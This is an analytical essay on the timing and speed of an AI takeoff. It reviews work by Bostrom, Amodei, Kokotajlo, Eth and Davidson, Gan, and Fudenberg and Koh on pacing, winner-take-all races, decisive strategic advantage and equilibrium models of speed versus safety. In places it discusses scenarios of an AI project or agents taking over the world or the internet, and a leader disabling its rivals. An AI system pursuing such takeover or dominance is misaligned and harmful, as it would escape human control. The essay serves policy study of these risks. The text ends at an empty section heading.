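An early start makes takeoff begin sooner but last longer. Suppose takeoff would begin in six years and last one year with a late start, but begin in four years and last two with an early start. The early start loses two years before takeoff and gains one during it, which is better only if that one year is more useful than the two lost. It might be, since researchers could test real systems and governments could respond to what they can see.

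Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now uses similar reasoning to argue for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He wants pacing, which means deliberately choosing how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it.

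Amodei's argument about 2023 is fairly convincing for alignment research, but less so for politics. He also wants more time for public debate, which would have been useful three years ago too. Laws and international agreements can take years, and governments could have started on them while the models were still weak.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that waiting also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In the paper's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone immediately. If the chance of that is x, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

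These numbers don't rule out a delay. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year. Delaying by a year therefore increases life expectancy if it raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 percent to just over 82 percent. If Amodei is right about how much safety research could achieve in a year or two, Bostrom's assumptions favour waiting. But if the research makes very little progress, waiting isn't worth much, which is close to what Amodei says about 2023.

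Bostrom also thinks extra time is most valuable late in development. In his more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study that system directly. Under many of the model's settings, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years. Amodei wants to slow down sooner because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

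Bostrom warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, and that any pause prolongs the world's exposure to harm from existing AI. Pachocki argues that defending against dangerous AI is the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this argument circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the defense against powerful AI. The approach could still work if careful developers got the stronger systems first and used them to fix weaknesses before anyone else could exploit them.

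Bostrom's calculations count only people who are alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to make extinction less likely. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström mentions that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's model suggests that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner.

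A late pause also has to be possible. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new law and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A developer acting alone could therefore pause for at most a few months before losing first place.

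## The argument that a winner-take-all race makes progress abrupt

The case for a gradual takeoff relies on companies selling what they build and learning from each other. People who expect an abrupt takeoff think that a race for a large enough prize could stop both. They claim that a huge prize for arriving first makes developers hurry, that a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability once AI does AI research, and that a leader that understands this will stop selling its best models and keep its discoveries secret. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

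### Why a large prize makes developers hurry

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it. If the winner might get a decisive strategic advantage, coming second could mean losing everything. Each project then has a reason to spend its money on the fastest route and to skip precautions that take time. Bostrom thought the risks could escalate, because a project that cuts corners to catch up gives its rivals a reason to do the same. A race dynamic doesn't require a real rival. In his view, the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled the race dynamic formally.

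The larger the prize for arriving first, the more reason a company has to race. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion either on improving its products, which would bring in $12 billion, or on extra research, which would raise its chance of arriving first by 2 percentage points. If arriving first is worth $100 billion, the extra chance is worth only $2 billion, and the company should improve its products. With a prize of $1 trillion, the extra chance is worth $20 billion, so the company should do the research. A larger prize also makes caution more expensive. A safety test that lowers the chance of winning by 1 percentage point costs the company $1 billion in expected winnings in the first case and $10 billion in the second.

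Developers in a race still have some reason to be careful. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to this part of Bostrom's book, points out that a developer whose AI destroys the world has won nothing. Even a selfish developer should therefore spend something on safety, though probably less than would be best for everyone. The guide also includes objections from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubts that safety and capability conflict as neatly as the simple model assumes. If customers reward responsible companies, for instance, a company might invest a lot in safety to make money. That seems right for faults that customers notice, but customer rewards give companies little reason to look for faults that would appear only in much more powerful systems.

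A large prize can make takeoff shorter, but it doesn't necessarily produce a jump or a single leader. If five developers all move money from products to research, they find the easy improvements sooner but may stay about level unless something other than the prize separates them.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. At today's pace, the rival is missing six months of progress. If AI then makes research ten times faster for both of them and the leader stays six months ahead, the rival is missing what would take five years at today's pace, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. The gap can grow this much without either company making a sudden discovery.

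Bostrom described a similar case in which takeoff speeds up partway through. A project needs a year to get from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later reaches the nine-month point in month 15, three months after the leader has finished. Bostrom thought this could be enough for the leader to disable its competitors, even though the two takeoffs overlapped.

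A six-month lead isn't unusual. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted, and found leads ranging from one month for human spaceflight to five years for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that two projects would almost certainly not go through takeoff at the same time if it lasted days or weeks, but that several probably would if it lasted many years. His examples were races between governments, and commercial AI developers may be closer together.

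### Whether AI research would keep getting faster

The lead matters most if research keeps speeding up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which better software alone makes progress faster and faster.

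Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the paper's simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers then available need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling can be faster still.

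Eth and Davidson summarise this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work required, so progress accelerates. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r doesn't change.

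| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is 32 times better | Time until it is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software had improved with how quickly research effort had grown. Image recognition gave about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Computer chess gave 0.8, and programs that solve a certain type of logic problem gave 3.5. They thought these figures missed some improvements, such as better ways of using a model after training, so they raised their estimate for AI to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, because researchers'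 computing power had grown during the years the data cover. That range includes both accelerating progress and progress that fizzles out. A thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at the low end and a little over three months at the high end.

A shortage of chips for experiments could hold back even a huge number of AI researchers, as in Davidson's earlier simulation. This is both the reason for lowering the estimate and the main objection to the whole idea. Forethought suggests several ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could choose experiments better and catch mistakes before running them. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Long training runs are another obstacle, but if training became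 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model.

Whether small experiments are good enough is very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how well research labour can replace compute. In the baseline model, labour replaces compute easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. The alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and under that assumption labour can hardly replace compute. The answer depends on which model describes AI research correctly, and the available data are limited.

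The work that AI can't yet do may also slow its progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more AI labour out of each chip and making AI able to do tasks that only people could do before. If research also needs tasks that AI still can't do, a company with a hundred times more AI labour may still have to wait for its human staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how this could cause a temporary spurt. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that step until it needs no compute, the total compute for training only halves, and then the spurt ends.

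Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the feedback loop can sustain itself yet. They put the return to research at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Given how strongly efficiency affects capability, they calculated that the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on a broad index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, or about 60 percent of that threshold. But the return seems to be increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

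The value of r also affects whether a lead grows or shrinks. When software doubles in a month, a developer that is one month ahead has software twice as good as its rival's. If doublings start at that pace and r is 0.5, the fourth takes eight months, and a one-month lead then makes the developer's software only about 9 percent better. If r is 2, the ninth doubling takes about two days, and a one-month lead leaves the rival far behind. A fizzle would therefore help rivals catch up even without leaks or agreements.

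### What happens if the leader goes quiet

Even if AI speeds up research, rivals can stay close by using the leader's discoveries. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the leader might stop sharing them. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

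Kokotajlo began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. So in an industrial age, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could dominate them. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

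Contrary to a common objection, a secretive project could get this far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything others publish as well as its own discoveries. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and the second-best project has 80. The leader can use 1,100 ideas, more than anyone else, even though outsiders discovered most of them. Having more ideas also helps it find new ones sooner.

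Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in takeoff and live on very large investments or government money. He noted that DeepMind was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. He didn't expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times more common just because research had sped up, since spies still have to work their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

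In his example, leaks cut the leader's one-year head start to six months, which he equated to 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that speed, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his 30-year standard only if progress became at least 60 times faster.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found in his argument

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of months ahead.

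He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind provided most of the push for both cars. The leader may still gain a little distance, but its lead in seconds becomes much shorter.

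The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Two companies each gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 50 more than its rival. The leader's research then becomes ten times faster, at 1,000 ideas a year. The rival speeds up six months later if the companies share nothing, or at the same time if some research is public.

| Situation a year after the speedup | Ideas the rival gains per year | Lead in ideas | Time the rival needs to catch up to the leader's present level | Lead in years of progress at the old rate |
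|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speedup, for comparison | 100 | 50 | 6 months | 0.5 |
| Neither company shares anything | 1,000 | 500 | 6 months | 5 |
| 900 ideas are public, the leader finds 100 and the rival finds 80 | 980 | 70 | 26 days | 0.7 |
| 700 ideas are public, the leader finds 300 and the rival finds 100 | 800 | 250 | Nearly 4 months | 2.5 |

A six-month lead becomes five years of progress only if the rival can't learn from the leader and public research doesn't help it catch up. When 90 percent of the leader's ideas are public, its lead in capability hardly grows, and its lead in time becomes much shorter.

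Kokotajlo's review lists several factors that could shorten or lengthen a lead, including the one he had missed.

| Shortens the lead | Lengthens the lead |
|---|---|
| A company that doesn't sell its innovations loses income, so rivals may outgrow it | Only the leader can use the innovations it keeps secret |
| Spies, hackers, leaks and staff who leave | Large companies can lobby for rules that keep competitors out |
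| General progress speeds up, so the same number of secrets is worth less time (the factor he had missed) | The leader finds it easier to attract talent and investment |
| | More users can provide more data, which improves the product |

With the missing factor included, Kokotajlo concluded that "my original argument was wrong" and that the factors on the right would have to be very strong. But he still thought that a lead of about four months to three years would probably be decisive during a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length were fairly common and could plausibly exist in AI research. He also thought it would probably be enough for a single company to be doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began.

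In the last row of the first table, a leader that finds 30 percent of its ideas itself is ahead after a year by two and a half years of progress at the old pace, far less than the 30 years in his military examples. If research became 100 times faster, with the same shares, the leader would be about 20 years ahead. So even the repaired argument works only with a very large speedup, a longer takeoff or a leader that does much more than 30 percent of the research. It also depends on a lead in AI research giving a similar lead in weapons and industry. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could rapidly improve at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other economically valuable work.

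### What a secretive leader gives up

A company that sells nothing has less money for chips. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2019 post, Christiano answered that companies let others use their technology because the payments let them develop more. Suppose two companies each have $10 billion a year for research. One sells its AI and doubles its budget every year, while the other keeps its AI secret and relies on investors for the same $10 billion each year. After three years the seller has $80 billion a year, and the secretive company's discoveries would have to make its research eight times as productive per dollar to keep up. If AI made the whole economy grow quickly, even investors who could easily fund the secretive company at first might be unable to a few years later.

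But a company can keep secrets and still earn income. Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out that Google earns money from its search algorithms without revealing them. An AI developer can likewise sell access to a model, or sell its second-best model and use the best one only for its own research (called internal deployment). A developer that held back its best model would lose only the extra income that model could have earned. That loss is much smaller than Christiano's reply suggests, and it makes partial secrecy more likely than the case Kokotajlo describes, in which a company lives entirely on investors' money.

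Staff who leave take secrets with them, and strict secrecy can also make it harder to replace them. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers like to publish because it shows other employers what they can do, so a company that forbids publishing may struggle to hire the best people. When the paper came out in 2017, most leading developers were fairly open, but they have since become more secretive about some things. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024, and almost no published results on how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improves with scale.

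Leaks through staff could also become rarer during takeoff, because if AI does most of the research, fewer people need to know how the newest methods work. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. A rival that falls far enough behind may also be unable to use what it learns about the leader's methods.

Secrecy may reduce haste, however. In the 2017 paper, Bostrom argues that sharing code and scientific ideas could make the race closer, leaving the winner no time for safety methods that cause delay. A company with a large secret lead could accept that delay if it knew how far ahead it was. So sharing makes a single dominant developer less likely but may also make every developer less careful. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and his co-authors now propose, in a roadmap called "AI 2040", that the United States and China make their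 AI research extremely transparent to prevent a race.

Rivals could also combine against a leader by sharing their discoveries with each other and refusing to sell to it. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder in AI research than in ordinary trade, because he believed progress depended more on a few exceptional people talking face to face. The coalition would also have to keep its discoveries from the leader, which is difficult for a large group. Christiano disagreed about what drives progress. He expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, with many companies trading chips, energy, data and software. If compute is as important as the objection to a software explosion suggests, Christiano's view is more plausible, since a leader that can't buy chips would soon have trouble using its secret ideas.

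The replies are weaker if the leader is a government. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo pointed out that a government could tax its whole AI industry to pay for a secret project. The project could use the industry's published ideas without sharing its own or selling anything, and its budget would grow with the industry.

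## What economic models of the race predict

Several researchers have built formal models of the trade-off between speed and safety in a race. They solve each model for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. In most of the models, rivalry makes developers faster or less careful than they would choose to be as a group. The size of the effect varies between models, as does whether developers could avoid it without government intervention.

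### Teams that give up safety to win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, published in 2016, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

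Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so skill matters more than recklessness when µ is high. The table shows the probability of disaster when µ is 2, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
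| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, and so, more surprisingly, does more knowledge of capabilities. When all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to the maximum of 1. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Teams with no knowledge of capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so they have less reason to give up safety for a small gain in score.

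Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only low-capability teams take risks in this case, and such a team rarely wins when there are five.

This model shows how a race can lead developers to abandon caution, but it does not estimate how long takeoff would last.

### A model with dates

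Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does estimate the length of takeoff. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows three developers from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestones of the AI Futures Project. Each developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, goes from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and its growth per month is

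dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the developer's compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by an AI of capability F. Compute doubles every six months. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) rises tenfold during takeoff. A developer that spends half its compute on research finishes in 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the scale and 3 on the second.

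The developers share the danger, because a disaster at one of them destroys the value of all three. The monthly risk of disaster depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers this risk at every later level of capability. A year of this research at the normal 5 percent of compute removes about 64 percent of the later danger. If safety knowledge didn't grow, going slower would just expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, and in Gan's calibration nobody would choose to do it.

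Speed also affects who wins. Every developer keeps a basic value if there is no disaster, and one of them wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals therefore wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

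Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets one research share for every developer. The rule maximises the developers' combined value without counting the interests of customers or the public. The comparison depends on how much danger another month of delay must remove to seem worthwhile.

Under the common rule, the answer is the rate at which developers discount the future, 0.25 percent a month. For a racing developer it is

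N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers this is 3 × 0.25 percent plus 7.5 percent × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. (These percentages refer to the monthly risks added up over the whole takeoff.) So a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

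The first term is larger than the discount rate because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term exists because a developer with a head start takes the prize from its rivals. A rule that binds every developer removes this motive, because they all arrive together and one of them gets the prize anyway.

In the model, racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of disaster. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 percent and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of disaster.

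The very small share is necessary because arrival dates respond weakly to research spending. If x is the research share in percent and T is the length of takeoff in months, Gan's arrival formula comes to

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket equals 1.828. If a developer halves its research share to 25 percent, the square root is 1.414, so the right-hand side is 3.586 and T is 22.1 months. Halving the share delays the developer by only about four months, because of the square root and because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

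The formula can also be used to find the research share from T. If T is 69, the left-hand side is 53.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 1.828 gives 28.9, whose square is about 834. The research share is therefore 50 percent divided by 834, or 0.06 percent, as Gan reports. The table shows other shares, with every developer using the same one.

| Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
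|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### Could anyone enforce 0.06 percent?

A research share of 0.06 percent is one chip in about 1,700. Developers would be using more than 80 times as much compute for safety research, so capability research would double if little more than 1 percent of their safety work also made AI more capable. Gan (2026) accepts in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that legitimate safety research can advance capability and that the two are hard to tell apart. An inspector could hardly enforce a limit this small, because it is smaller than the uncertainty about which work counts as capability research.

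The calculation also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it would grow about 2,900-fold, and nearly all of it would serve customers whose AI was improving very slowly. Investors would probably stop paying for so many chips long before then. If compute grew more slowly, takeoff would take even longer at the same research share. A real rule could therefore stretch takeoff to 69 months with a less extreme limit on research, but it would no longer be the rule that Gan's model describes.

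A more practical case limits the delay in the end of takeoff to 12 months. The best common rule within that limit sets the research share at 7.7 percent, and takeoff then lasts 30 months with a 47 percent chance of disaster. That is still a large improvement on racing, but a much smaller one than in the headline comparison.

### How much the prize matters

Racing differs from the common rule because developers compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it causes. The share of this difference that Gan attributes to competition depends on which of the two causes he removes first.

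If Gan removes the contest first, developers cut research to 0.33 percent and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each developer count all the danger from its own research, developers devote 3.1 percent to research and the chance falls to 33 percent. The contest then accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Its share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters so much because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason for speed, including the prize.

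The order of removal matters less for the length of takeoff. The arrival formula gives a takeoff of about 55 months without the contest, and about 37 months if the contest remains but developers count all of the danger they create. The contest therefore explains about 72 percent of the extra months if it is removed first and about 63 percent if removed second.

These results assume that full-speed development is extremely dangerous. If the chance of disaster is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap in risk when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, or 44 percent on average. The common rule would also be less strict, with its research share rising to 0.72 percent, which gives a takeoff of about four years by the arrival formula.

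### More developers, careful developers and open publication

The next table shows what happens when one feature of the race changes. The lengths in the last two rows come from applying the arrival formula to Gan's research shares.

| Change | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three racing developers) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
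| Four or five developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Everyone must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| One developer cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |

In this model, competition makes takeoff shorter. With a single developer, both extra motives for speed disappear, and the formula gives the same pace as the common rule. Gan assumes that each new developer brings its own compute, and that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own danger instead, research shares can fall as developers join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

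The rows with four or five developers also show a weakness in the model. Developers that spend 95 percent on research and 5 percent on safety have nothing left for customers, which is possible because Gan leaves customer income out of what they maximise. Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff relies on that income, since it makes weaker systems worth building and selling. Gan also assumes that capability grows smoothly, so the model has no bearing on whether takeoff would include jumps. It is evidence about how a prize affects speed when the rest of the market is left out.

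Because the rule on safety spending lowers the risk, developers have less reason to hold back. They put all their remaining compute into research and finish about two months sooner. Gan expects a similar effect from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the chance of disaster falls only 27 percent as much as it would if the same limit bound all three. The two rivals slow down a little because they have less competition for the prize, but they finish only about two months later than they otherwise would. With a smaller prize, they might even speed up. When one of N developers slows slightly, its rivals slow in response only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value that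 every survivor keeps. With three developers, the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan uses, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others.

Open publication works much better, at least in its ideal form, where every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so the prize gives developers no reason to hurry. Each developer's research also speeds up all the others and adds to the danger they share, so no developer can gain time for itself while leaving most of the risk to the rest. Gan shows that developers would then voluntarily choose the pace that the common rule would set.

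Actual publication would fall short of this. Delaying publication or keeping some research private gives the publisher a head start. Foreign rivals can also read what domestic developers publish. Bostrom's warning that openness could make a race closer and more careless applies to these imperfect cases, where developers share enough to stay level but can still win by a small margin.

### What Gan assumes and where the model breaks down

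The 18 months, the three developers and the 75 percent chance of disaster are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research, and chooses the value of a head start that makes them do so. The model therefore can't confirm that a race would take 18 months. It adds a comparison with a common rule, which depends on further assumptions about safety research. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict safety rules would cut the chance of disaster to about 40 percent, and Gan used this guess to set how quickly safety knowledge grows.

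The research share is one of the few inputs Gan could check against real data. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that must have been safety work and other internal use, but the figure suggests that a starting share of 50 percent is not too high. A higher starting share wouldn't change the results as long as it still gave an 18-month takeoff.

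If a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value for the head start makes developers choose 50 percent. The same danger is then packed into less time, so getting through takeoff quickly avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals spend 50 percent would do better either to almost stop or to race as hard as possible. If Gan instead keeps the original value of a head start, developers spend the maximum of 95 percent and finish in seven months. This is a serious limitation because many of the forecasts people worry about most involve takeoffs of less than a year.

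The fit also fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 percent, because developers would then spend more than 50 percent even without a prize. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5 to 10 percent, but thinks the model should use a higher figure because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. For anyone who thinks the risk is only 5 percent, the finding that the prize causes most of the speed carries little weight.

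The comparison with a common rule is more robust. When Gan varies the length of the full-speed takeoff from 9 to 36 months, takeoff under the common rule still takes between 63 and 84 months.

### When developers can react to each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout takeoff, so it can't slow down when a rival does or punish a rival that speeds up. Real developers can do both, and some of their leaders have hinted that they might. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

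*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other. Each advances at full speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes only from moving the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. Both firms then keep earning from the technology they have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival were standing still, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

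In the simplest version of the model, a step forward raises a firm's profits by the same percentage whatever its rival has done, and the two firms stop exactly where a single firm would. If a lead wins customers, competition carries them further. With numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, the firms stop after 1.0 units of time if they always split the market evenly, but after between 1.9 and 3.5 if market share depends on who is ahead.

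Delays in noticing what a rival does can break this cooperation. If a firm stops and its rival takes a long time to notice, the rival keeps advancing and taking its customers. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, that threshold is 15 units of time. If the units are years, this is far longer than any of the takeoffs discussed here, but the example assumes a 63 percent chance of disaster in every year of racing. Firms that face less danger need to notice sooner to cooperate, and at 45 percent a year the threshold falls to 7 years.

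A second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to slow down, stop and start again. The safe level of capability rises steadily at a speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above that level. A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the danger from racing compares with two limits.

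| Danger from racing | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Firms that are level at the safe limit don't keep to it |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing throughout is not |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safe capability rises at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If it rises at 90 percent of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at a much lower level of danger. Pacing also delays firms less when safety improves quickly. Firms that stay at the safe limit take twice as long as racing firms to reach the same capability if safe capability rises at half of top speed, but only about 11 percent longer if it rises at 90 percent.

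Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would usually be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race. This is close to Gan's conclusion about one developer's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic than Gan about voluntary agreement because the threat of a future race can sustain it in their model, whereas Gan's developers cannot make such a threat.

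The threat works only if firms can see each other's progress. When a company uses its best model internally before releasing it, its rivals learn about a breach late, when they can no longer undo its lead. In the middle range of danger, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can last only if this delay is below a certain limit. With α, β and g as in the first case above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger, the limit under their formula is about 0.6 units of time if the danger is 0.9, but less than 0.1 if it is 0.6. Partial secrecy is therefore most harmful when firms consider the risk moderate.

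*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause agreed by two countries. The country that is behind gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, so if the leader stops, a six-month gap takes 12 months to close. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a country that secretly restarted could close the same gap in less than six months. The other country then has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

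### Why firms might race at a loss

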